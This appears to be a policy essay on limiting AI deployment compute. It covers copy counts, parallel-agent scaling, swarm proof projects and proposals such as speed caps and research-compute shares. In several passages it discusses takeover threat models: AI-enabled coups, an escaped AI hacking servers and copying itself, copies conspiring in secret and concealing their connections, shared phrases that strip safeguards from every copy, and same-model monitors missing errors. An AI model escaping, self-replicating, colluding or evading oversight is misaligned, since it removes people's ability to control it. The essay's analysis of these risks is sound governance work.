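When Chismon made this argument in September, nobody had yet seen attacks increase to match the rise in fixes, but two months later the NCSC had seen such an increase. The attackers' advantage may not last, because a well-designed fix protects a system against every later attempt to use the same flaw. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that made it so dangerous.

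### Power without other people's cooperation

The copies could also be dangerous if they do exactly what they are told. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power has so far needed many other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders, resign or tell a journalist. If AI does their work, that check disappears. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans".

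Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and small groups with exclusive access to the most useful abilities. The copies used in such a coup only have to be as good as the people they replace, so a cap at human level does not rule one out. Making AI more obedient could increase the danger. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that many dangers of superhuman AI would remain even if developers could make it reliably do what people want. One is that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of the economy and then take over governments, or be taken over by them.

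Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the case for this route relies on history and on reasoning about incentives. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that a large AI workforce would be useful in domestic politics, unlike a nuclear arsenal, which a president could hardly use to become dictator because threatening one's own cities achieves little.

Much of power is physical, which weakens the argument that many limited copies would be dangerous. Copies can draft orders and read reports, but they can't guard a building or repair a power line. When Rodriguez said robotics is difficult, Kokotajlo answered that a company with superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots. In the meantime, he said, it could hire millions of unskilled people, with an AI watching through each worker's phone and explaining where every part goes.

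*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects very rapid industrial growth once AI is doing most research, though perhaps after a delay of a few years. Its model combines cognitive labour, C, with physical inputs such as equipment, P, into a total research effort of

C^0.7 × P^0.3

If cognitive labour grows 1,000-fold and equipment stays the same, research effort grows about 126-fold. This kind of equation assumes that extra thinking can always partly compensate for missing equipment. The alternative estimate of σ (the elasticity of substitution) for AI research is close to 0, which would mean that extra thinking can barely compensate at all.

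These replies are much less convincing for capped models, since both sources are about far more powerful AI. Hiring millions of people would also make the ruler depend on other people's cooperation again. But these workers would be easier to replace than experts, and each might see only a small part of the plan. Much of what keeps a regime in power is also office work, such as reading intercepted messages or writing propaganda, which a language model can do without a robot.

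Other companies and governments will have their own copies, and Kokotajlo treats this as the main remedy. In his group's recommended future, AI development pauses at the level of top human experts, and many companies in several countries catch up. Customers can then choose between similar products whose makers must disclose how they trained them, and no single company has an army of AIs that others can't match.

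### The same fault in every copy

If a company runs 100,000 copies of one model, they may all make the same mistakes, whereas 100,000 human employees make different ones.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model, and in some unusual situation each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful. If the copies fail independently, about 100 of them will fail, almost always between 70 and 130, and the company can plan for that. If they all share exactly the same fault, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 100,000 fail together, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only in the second can everything that relies on the copies fail at once.

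When many computers run the same software, one fault can make them all fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Copies of an AI model could share subtler faults, such as a tendency to trust a certain kind of false document or to drop their safeguards when given a certain phrase. An attacker who finds such a phrase can use it on every copy. Shared faults also weaken a common safety measure, in which one AI checks the work of another. If both are copies of the same model, the checker may miss the errors that the first copy makes.

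In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo goes further and argues that if a few companies each run a million copies of their one to three best AIs, most decisions will come from about ten minds. Nobody yet knows how to choose those minds' values reliably. A million copies with bad intentions might not disagree among themselves the way a million people would.

Copies are less uniform than this suggests, because their instructions and the other text they are given strongly affect what they do. They also have one safety advantage over a human workforce, because once a developer corrects a fault, the correction can reach every copy within hours. This works well for faults that show up early and do limited damage, but less well for a fault that appears only in a rare crisis, when many organisations depend on the copies too heavily to switch them off.

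### Where a limit on the total would help

A deployment-compute budget is most directly relevant to the danger of being outnumbered. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year allows 160,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, far fewer than several hundred million. Copies that earned money could not legally use it to run more copies than the budget allows.

But Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes against relying on such a limit. If people restrict human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power, the rest of the hardware still exists, and he borrows Carl Shulman's comparison of it to dry tinder waiting for a spark. One escaped AI could hack a few servers, copy itself, recruit human helpers and rent more servers. It would need only 20 doublings to go from one copy to a million. The budget would not constrain it, and few other AIs would be competing for the same servers. A budget is therefore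 safer if people switch off and secure the unused chips, or never make them.

Whether a compute budget limits AI research depends on what it counts. If it covers only services to customers, it doesn't limit internal research, which is the most worrying use. If it sets one total for customer services and internal deployment, a developer can neglect its customers and put nearly all its copies to work on research. A limit on inference would also fail to cover the many experiments that consist of training small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats inference, experiments and training as separate possible bottlenecks. A limit on compute for AI research that covers all three would work whether σ is high or low.

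A budget would do very little against attacks in bulk. An agent like the one in Argentina, working for 90 minutes at 100 tokens a second, would use about 3×10¹⁷ FLOP if each token takes 600 billion FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year would allow about 300 million such attacks. Even if rereading long histories multiplied the computing power for each attack by 100, the budget would still allow 3 million. Many attackers also don't depend on the developer's budget. The NCSC mentions cheap open models, which people can run on their own hardware, and illegal resale of access to commercial ones. Installing security fixes promptly would prevent far more harm than a budget would.

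The concentration of power depends more on each developer's share of compute than on the total. If a budget halves everyone's compute, the largest developer is as dominant as before. A cap that binds only the largest developer would narrow the gap. Governments could concentrate power further by exempting themselves or by rationing compute to reward their friends. Some abuses also need surprisingly little compute. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2×10¹¹ FLOP to read a token, so 10²⁶ FLOP a year is enough to read 3,400 words a day from each of 300 million people.

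When copies of a model share a fault, running fewer of them would reduce the damage from each failure, but failures would be just as frequent. Giving each developer a compute budget might also lead society to depend on a wider range of models, because once a popular developer ran out of compute, some of its customers would have to go elsewhere. This benefit would be smaller if competitors had trained their models on the popular model's output, since their models could have picked up some of its faults.

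## How much does adding more copies achieve?

A limit on total compute only makes sense if more copies get much more done. On separate jobs, such as answering customers or probing networks, ten times as many copies can do about ten times as much work. On a single project, such as designing a better model, the gain is smaller because some steps have to wait for others and copies duplicate one another's work. Estimates of the gain from ten times as many copies on one project range from almost nothing to about fivefold, depending mainly on how well the work can be divided.

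### Two simple models

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, covers tasks with a part that nobody can divide. If p is the share of the work that is divisible and N is the number of copies, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 90 days of that work can be divided among copies. Ten copies would do the divisible part in nine days but still need ten days for the rest, so they would finish in 19 days, 5.3 times as fast as one copy. A thousand copies would take just over ten days, and no number of copies could finish in less than ten, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

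Most projects don't split neatly into a part that can be divided among agents and a part that can't. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams of agents working on networks of steps, where a step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a project has 100 steps of equal length and its longest chain has 20, no team can finish more than five times as fast as one agent.

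The second model uses a parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda):

progress per day ∝ N^λ

Doubling the number of copies doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, while extra copies add nothing if λ is 0. Economists use the same equation for human researchers and call the lost progress "stepping on toes", because researchers working in parallel often pursue the same ideas. The table gives a project's speed relative to that of a single copy.

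| Model | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, 90 per cent divisible | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| λ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 250 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| λ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 | 16,000 |

Speed keeps rising with the number of copies under the exponent model but levels off under Amdahl's law, so the two give very different estimates for a million copies. Under both, a computing budget slows a single project by a smaller proportion than it cuts the copies. With λ at 0.4, a developer that loses 90 per cent of its copies keeps 40 per cent of its speed. Under Amdahl's law, going from 1,000 copies to 100 reduces speed by only about 7 per cent.

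### Exponents for AI research

Toby Ord has estimated λ for teams of AI agents. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, so each agent used about half as many. The four agents work in parallel, so they could in theory finish in half the time, which implies a λ of 0.5. More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, so λ lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ord had hoped for a lower value. With λ this high, swarms of agents could make a runaway acceleration of AI research more likely.

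The equation quoted earlier from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also has an exponent of 0.7 on cognitive labour, but there the reason is that extra thinkers run short of equipment. Both losses could apply at once. If copies duplicate work with a λ of 0.5 and also run short of equipment, the combined exponent is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and ten times as many copies make only 2.2 times as much progress.

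Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the whole economy, separates compute used to train larger models from compute used to run more instances of existing ones. It tracks the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of digital labour available for each of those tasks. In the model, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from running more instances, much as indivisible work limits the gains from adding processors in Amdahl's law.

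The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of agents will help much with the hardest research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents add a lot of speed but much less intelligence, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very fast and may stop altogether. Naam also argues that the studies predicting an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found.

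Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens are treated as copies, λ is about 0.1. One would expect this result if chips for experiments limit progress more than labour does, a possibility discussed in the previous section in terms of σ (the elasticity of substitution).

Counting experiments is a poor way to measure progress, since researchers with more help may run better experiments rather than more of them, and agents also spend tokens on work outside experiments. Naam and Ord are also partly measuring different things. Ord's exponent describes how quickly a team reaches a result that one agent could reach with more tokens, while Naam is mostly asking whether a team can reach results that one agent couldn't. Naam accepts that there is little data and that new evidence could change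 the conclusion.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use extra copies is to have each one try the same problem and keep the best answer. Brown and colleagues tested this on real software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one succeeded for 56 per cent of the bugs, more than the best system of the time fixed with one attempt.

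That gain is large, but much smaller than it would have been if every bug had a 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt. In that case, 20 attempts would have fixed 97 per cent of them. The model must have had almost no chance of fixing many of the bugs that remained. Repeated sampling also needs a reliable way to recognise a right answer, such as a set of software tests. On tasks where Brown and colleagues had no such check, they chose the most common answer or used another model to score the answers, and results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

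Independent copies can't learn from one another's mistakes. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared findings through a common directory, without assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, three communicating agents solved as many tasks as 13 independent ones, and five matched 33. A team could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could. Success rates were still low, at about 8 per cent or less.

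These ratios suggest that an exponent measured on isolated copies will understate what a team can do. They don't mean that five agents did 33 times the work of one, because the comparison is with independent attempts, which have steeply diminishing returns.

The benefit carried over to research-like work. One challenge was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. A team of four agents got it down to 1,957 bytes at 99.4 per cent accuracy, while the best of four agents working separately needed 3,160 bytes and the best known human solution 2,461. Park and colleagues add that independent agents may do better when compute is short or when there is no clear measure of progress. Much real research has no such measure, and people often don't know for months whether an idea is any good.

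### Dividing a problem among agents

In the experiments above, every agent worked on the whole problem. A team can instead split the problem up, and the results then depend heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and form of organisation. The forms included a single agent, teams with a coordinator, teams whose members talked freely, and teams whose members never talked. Each team had the same total compute budget as the single agent, so each member had less compute than the single agent did. The experiments therefore show the effect of dividing a fixed amount of compute among more copies, which is the choice a developer would face under a compute budget.

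On financial analysis, where agents can look into different documents at the same time, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1 per cent and single agents scored 34.9 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. On planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents scored 56.8 per cent, while the different types of team scored from 17.0 to 34.6 per cent, or 39 to 70 per cent lower in relative terms.

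The reason can be seen in the logs of a task to craft a stone wall. One agent can do this in three moves, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used compute that could have been used for reasoning.

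Teams were also 2 to 15 per cent worse at fixing software bugs. Kim and colleagues find that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain and the overhead of coordination stays the same. If that holds for newer models, better models would make teams less useful on any given task, though developers would presumably move the teams on to harder ones. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the newest models tested were from GPT-5's generation, two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and the statistical model explains just 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

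How developers organise AI agents can matter more than how many they run. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, compared an old and a new version of its agent swarm on a large programming task. According to The Decoder, the old swarm saved 68,000 changes to the shared code in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but most of this work was wasted. Agents' changes conflicted more than 70,000 times, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new version, and 1,173 agents competed to edit a single file. After four hours, the new swarm's runs scored 73 to 85 per cent, and the old one's scored 11 to 77. In a typical failure Cursor describes, two planning agents independently design the same thing. Judging the old swarm by its compute or activity would have greatly overestimated what it achieved.

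Copies that work for different people can also coordinate poorly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some agents stalled as the teams grew. Agents that shared a budget did better with a leader and clearly stated priorities. This is some evidence that millions of copies with separate employers would not easily act as one, though the agents in the study were trying to serve their users, not to conspire.

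### Two very large proofs

The most impressive recent results from teams of agents are in formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. Both projects below used Lean, a programming language made for this purpose.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and about six billion tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the people involved sometimes encouraged the agents or suggested what to do first. A typical instruction was that one topic "sounds high priority". The people supplied none of the mathematics, and the only code they wrote was a single line stating the theorem.

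The agents had other kinds of human help. They followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof and built on a large library of mathematics that people had formalised. Anthropic explains that the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform designed by researchers at Columbia University. It keeps a map of every statement and what it depends on, so agents can see which pieces are ready to prove.

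Axiom Math, an AI company, took on the much longer proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a type of mathematical symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof. People seem to have given the agents more direction than at Anthropic. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint that the team gave the agents at the start, and credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematics.

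Anthropic then repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. The agents organised themselves through a shared database, with one leading and 999 helping. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. But they used a newer model, and Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the first project.

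Judging by the token counts, only part of the speed-up came from the extra agents. The second team wrote about two billion tokens, a third as many as the first team, at roughly 19,000 a second compared with 6,300. It had more than ten times as many agents but wrote only about three times as fast, and the rest of the gain came from needing fewer tokens. Its 1,000 agents averaged 19 tokens a second each, probably because many of them spent much of their time waiting for work or for Lean to check a proof.

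Formalisation is close to ideal for a large team because the proof already exists, it splits into thousands of statements, and Lean rejects every mistake. New research rarely has all three advantages, but large teams may help there too. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit a big swarm for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. But without a comparable attempt by a smaller team, nobody can say how much the size of the swarm contributed.

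These projects also use very little of a compute budget. At 600 billion FLOP a token, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, six billion tokens take 3.6×10²¹ FLOP. Even if using a larger model and rereading long histories increased this total 100-fold, a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year would cover about 280 such projects.

### Speed instead of numbers

Adding copies speeds up only the work that can be divided among them, while running a copy faster also speeds up steps that must be done in sequence. If 90 per cent of a project can be divided, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one copy would, and a single copy running ten times as fast finishes it in a tenth of the time.

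The exponent leads to the same conclusion. If N copies each work at speed s, progress is proportional to s × N^λ. If a developer with a fixed number of tokens per second runs a hundredth as many copies, each 100 times as fast, progress on a single project rises by a factor of 100^(1−λ), which is 10 if λ is 0.5 and about 4 if λ is 0.7. In practice, running copies faster reduces the total number of tokens, as described earlier, but it can still increase progress. With λ at 0.5, making copies ten times as fast increases progress as long as their number falls less than 100-fold.

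Developers already let customers pay for faster generation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. To get the same speedup from more copies, a customer would need about six copies if λ is 0.5, and would pay for 2.5 times as many tokens, which is more expensive than fast mode. If λ is 0.7, using more copies would be cheaper. Customers also reach the limit on speed sooner, because they can always add copies but can't buy a faster mode than the developer offers.

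As in Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that can't be sped up limit the gain from faster thinking. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that run at a fixed pace, even infinitely fast copies can at most double its speed. Faster copies therefore help most in mathematics, software and theory, where there is little to wait for, and least in work that needs a laboratory or a long training run.

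### Limits on the total and limits per task

Copies can work together on one problem, so a regulator can't cleanly separate how much a developer does in total from how well it does on a single task. The developer from the first section, with 100,000 H100s, could run 8,000 systems under a rate limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. If λ is 0.5, all 8,000 working together make as much progress as one system running 89 times as fast. Under the rate limit alone, the developer would keep most of that advantage on work that divides well, but little of it on work that doesn't.

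A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year would cut the team to 317 systems, which together would do as much as one system running 18 times as fast. The developer would lose 96 per cent of its compute but only 80 per cent of its speed on the project. If λ is 0.7, it would lose about 90 per cent of its speed.

Diminishing returns also make bursts less attractive for research. The same yearly budget would let all 8,000 systems run for two weeks. With λ at 0.5, they would make about a fifth as much progress in that time as 317 systems would make in a year. A developer in a race might accept that loss to get a result sooner. Diminishing returns don't apply to thousands of separate jobs, such as attacks on different networks, so a burst achieves as much as a year of steady work.

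One very fast copy uses as much of a FLOP budget as ten slower copies that together generate the same number of tokens, but it can get further on a problem whose steps must be done in order. A regulator worried mainly about the pace of AI research would therefore want to limit the speed of each system as well as the total computing power used.

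## What limits have been proposed for developers?

None of the best-known proposals for AI developers would cap the total computing power a developer may use to run its models. Aguirre would limit how fast any one AI system may run. The forecasting group that wrote AI 2027 would limit the share of compute a company may spend on improving its models, and let it use the rest to serve more customers. Caputo suggests counting inference towards the thresholds in AI law, which would bring more models under the rules without capping anything. A government could combine parts of these plans into a cap on the total, but each plan as written would let a developer run more copies of its models than it does today.

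### A speed limit for each system

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments impose two hard limits on companies that build or host AI systems, mainly to prevent superintelligence. The total compute that goes into any output of a model could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and a system could not use more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s to produce outputs. Nobody had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre wrote this in 2025. Governments could adjust both limits later.

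The chapter equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s, so the speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at top speed. This assumes 16-bit precision; at 8-bit precision, the equivalent is 50,000. The limit is 10,000 times the rate limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in the earlier examples, and 100,000 times one estimate of the speed of a human brain.

Aguirre would limit running as well as training because the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute for both. He prefers to regulate compute because it is scarce and countable, and because only a few companies make the chips. But he concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. He thinks the caps probably wouldn't stop an AGI that could seriously disrupt society unless they were quite low. Governments might also have to lower the caps over time as algorithms improve.

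For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies mostly on licensing and liability. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI would have to pay for the harm it does even if they were not at fault. One way to avoid this strict liability would be to stay at or below a tenth of the caps, which is 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

### When many copies count as one system

Whether the speed limit restricts the number of copies depends on what counts as one system. The chapter describes a system "of connected neural networks and other software", and the essay's *Appendixes* give a more exact rule. For any output, such as one answer, the regulator counts every calculation that could have changed it. This includes the model's training, the calculations that produced the answer, and any AI work that went into the input. The regulator traces the input back to the last point where a person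 significantly changed it. The system's speed is the increase in this total from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

If two copies of a model answer questions for different customers, neither copy's calculations can affect the other's answers. Each copy's speed is therefore counted separately and is far below the limit. A developer can run as many such copies as its chips allow. If the copies send each other messages, each one's answers depend on the other's calculations, so the regulator has to add their speeds together. A thousand agents attacking one company, as in the Hugging Face case, would probably count as a single system.

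Even so, that single system could be very large. A copy of a trillion-parameter model that writes 10 tokens a second uses about 2×10¹³ FLOP/s, so 5 million copies could work together without exceeding the limit. A company with a million H100s could also run ten separate systems at the limit. Aguirre's rule would therefore do little to prevent the dangers of large numbers of copies, except when an enormous number of them work on one project.

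The definition has odd effects if read literally. Suppose a copy works for two months without human input and then sends its conclusions to a second copy, which replies a second later. The reply depends on everything the first copy did, about 10²⁰ FLOP, and all of it counts toward the total within that one second. A single message would therefore put two ordinary copies over the limit, so a workable rule would have to average over a longer period. A developer could also avoid the limit by having an employee rewrite the messages between two teams of copies, so that the teams count separately. Copies that conspire in secret will not report their connection to the regulator, although Aguirre suggests that chips could have a built-in list of the other chips they may communicate with.

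*Keep the Future Human* is also inconsistent about the 10²⁷ FLOP limit. The chapter applies it to all the compute behind an output, but a table in the appendixes applies it to training alone. Under the chapter's version, a connected system running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach the limit in 116 days, even if training had used no compute. It would then have to stop, or bring in a person to change its input. This version would limit the compute one project could use over its lifetime, but not the total a developer could use.

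Aguirre's plan comes closest to a deployment-compute budget with a feature he calls metered inference. A chip would perform only a licensed amount of computation, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, and then stop until it received a new licence. Aguirre proposes this mainly so that a regulator could turn a model off by refusing to renew its licence. If the regulator also limited the total computation licensed to a company each year, the company would have a deployment-compute budget.

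### Moving compute from research to customers

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow the most advanced AI. A week later came the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives four options for American law:

- a pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle
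- minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research
- a ban on using models for AI research until about nine months after their training ends
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would estimate

The minimum shares are the most relevant to a budget. In the group's example, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, or work that makes models more capable. The company would have to publish its safety research, including nearly all the code. The regulator would then not need to decide which projects are really about safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all the work and share the results with its competitors. The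 group still assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent of compute for capabilities research would.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose capping the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. Companies would log all their computing work and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. The table gives their two examples, with and without a cap.

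| Use of compute | No cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, mostly safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The definition of capabilities research is deliberately broad. It covers anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, including experiments, training runs, generating data and the company's own coding agents. Customer traffic also counts if the company later trains on it. The total that counts towards the cap is therefore 66 per cent in the example without a cap and 20 per cent in the example with one.

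In their blog summary of the plan, Larsen and Dean recommend a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up stronger rules. Their colleague Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

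A simple model shows why a cap this strict might delay progress by only about a year. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that

speed of progress ∝ (share for capabilities research × total compute)^0.5

Cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent then reduces the speed to 48 per cent of what it was. The company's total compute also keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's scenario, so within 13 months the company would have as much compute for capabilities research as it had before the cap. It would still be well behind where it would have been without the cap. A cap set in FLOP would not loosen in this way, but the government would have to choose a number for each company and decide how to treat new companies.

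Dean and Larsen's cap covers experiments as well as large training runs. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a rule delays only large training runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the company can use them all at once when the delay ends. Other countries could also steal the algorithms before then.

The AI Futures Project admits that with a constant percentage, most of the slowdown comes while models are still fairly weak. The extra time would be more useful later, when there are more dangerous models to contain and more capable ones to help with safety research.

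### The effect on the number of copies

These plans would leave more compute for customers, which is the opposite of what a deployment-compute budget would do. In Dean and Larsen's examples, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. If a company had a million H100-equivalents, each producing the 460 tokens a second estimated earlier, and each copy ran at 10 tokens a second, the number of copies working for customers would rise from about 8.7 million to 23 million. A pause under the AI Futures Project's first option would raise that number to as many as 46 million. The total number of copies would grow by less, because the company would run fewer agents for its own research.

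A deployment-compute budget would hold the number down. The company in the example would have to leave 39 per cent of its chips idle, instead of 7, to keep customers' share at 19 per cent under the same cap on research. That would be very expensive, and the AI Futures Project chose its approach partly so that companies could keep earning money. The group lists absolute limits and idle compute among possible ways to slow AI, but it recommends neither.

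Moving compute to customers makes sense if the main danger is AI research that speeds itself up. Copies of a model that answer customers' questions don't directly improve the next model, and they work for many different people, who are unlikely to want the same thing. But if the main danger is that AIs come to outnumber the people who might resist them, the same policy could increase it.

Gan's model gives some support for taking compute for safety research from other research rather than from customers. For each choice, it compares the reduction in risk with the service customers lose. Slowing research also hurts customers, because better models arrive later, but this loss is small if research uses most of the compute. Gan finds that once research's share exceeds 64 per cent, taking compute from research removes the same risk with less loss to customers. One leading lab's accounts for 2026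 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers.

But Gan assumes that the risk depends only on how capable the AI models are and how much people know about making them safe, not on how many copies customers use. Gan's model therefore leaves out the danger that a deployment-compute budget is meant to reduce, and can't show whether reducing it is worthwhile.

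Gan's analysis suggests that how the freed chips are used matters a great deal. In the main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from an illustration by the AI Futures Project rather than from data. Shifting some compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. A deployment-compute budget that left the chips idle would not have this benefit.

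Competition with China is another reason to let developers serve more customers. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which it can increasingly turn into AI workers for the economy and, if necessary, the military. A tight limit on deployment would give up some of that advantage, but a cap on research would not.

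### Separate budgets for internal and external use

A regulator might want to limit computing power for research and for customer service separately, because their dangers differ. Neither Aguirre nor the AI Futures Project proposes separate FLOP budgets for the two uses, but a regulator could set them using the categories in Dean and Larsen's disclosures.

A developer with a single budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year could use all 160,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example for its own research. If the regulator reserved 80 per cent of the budget for customers, only 32,000 copies could do research. With λ (the parallelisation exponent) between 0.5 and 0.7, the 160,000 copies would make progress two to three times as fast as the 32,000, as long as they had enough chips for experiments. Separate budgets for research and customers would also let a regulator raise one without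 raising the other, for example so that a hospital service can grow while research does not.

Companies would have a strong incentive to disguise AI research as customer use. Lifland points out that a company could have a customer do AI research with its models and then bring the results back in, or could do the research with a competitor's models. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Neither promise would cover a customer who publishes a good idea for an algorithm.

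Some internal copies also make AI safer, such as those that test new models or watch for misuse. If these copies counted toward the same computing limit as capabilities research, a company in a hurry would be tempted to run fewer of them. A regulator could exempt them, but would need a reliable way to tell which copies were doing safety work. Current law offers little guidance. According to Ansari, the EU AI Act covers systems that a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but how its duties apply to inference is still largely not worked out.

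Several proposals limit internal use by time instead of compute. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests requiring developers to test each new version of a leading model for a fixed period before using it internally for anything else. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before its new models may help improve the next ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

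A required wait before deploying a new model gives testers time to find problems, but it doesn't limit the number of copies. The company can run a million copies of the previous model during the wait and a million of the new one the day it ends. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a wait, or slightly better, and would ideally have both. The cap would slow research immediately, and the wait would have more effect in the long run.

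### Counting all compute together

Inference scaling lets developers stay below a threshold that counts only pretraining, so Caputo suggests counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether it is a frontier model that has to follow stricter rules. Under his proposal, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would watch for inference that used much more compute than the model's training had, and would report it to regulators unless the user had permission or was a trusted party.

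A regulator could learn something about the scale of a developer's work from the total computing power it uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on the size of any single project, even if the cloud company knows nothing about the work.

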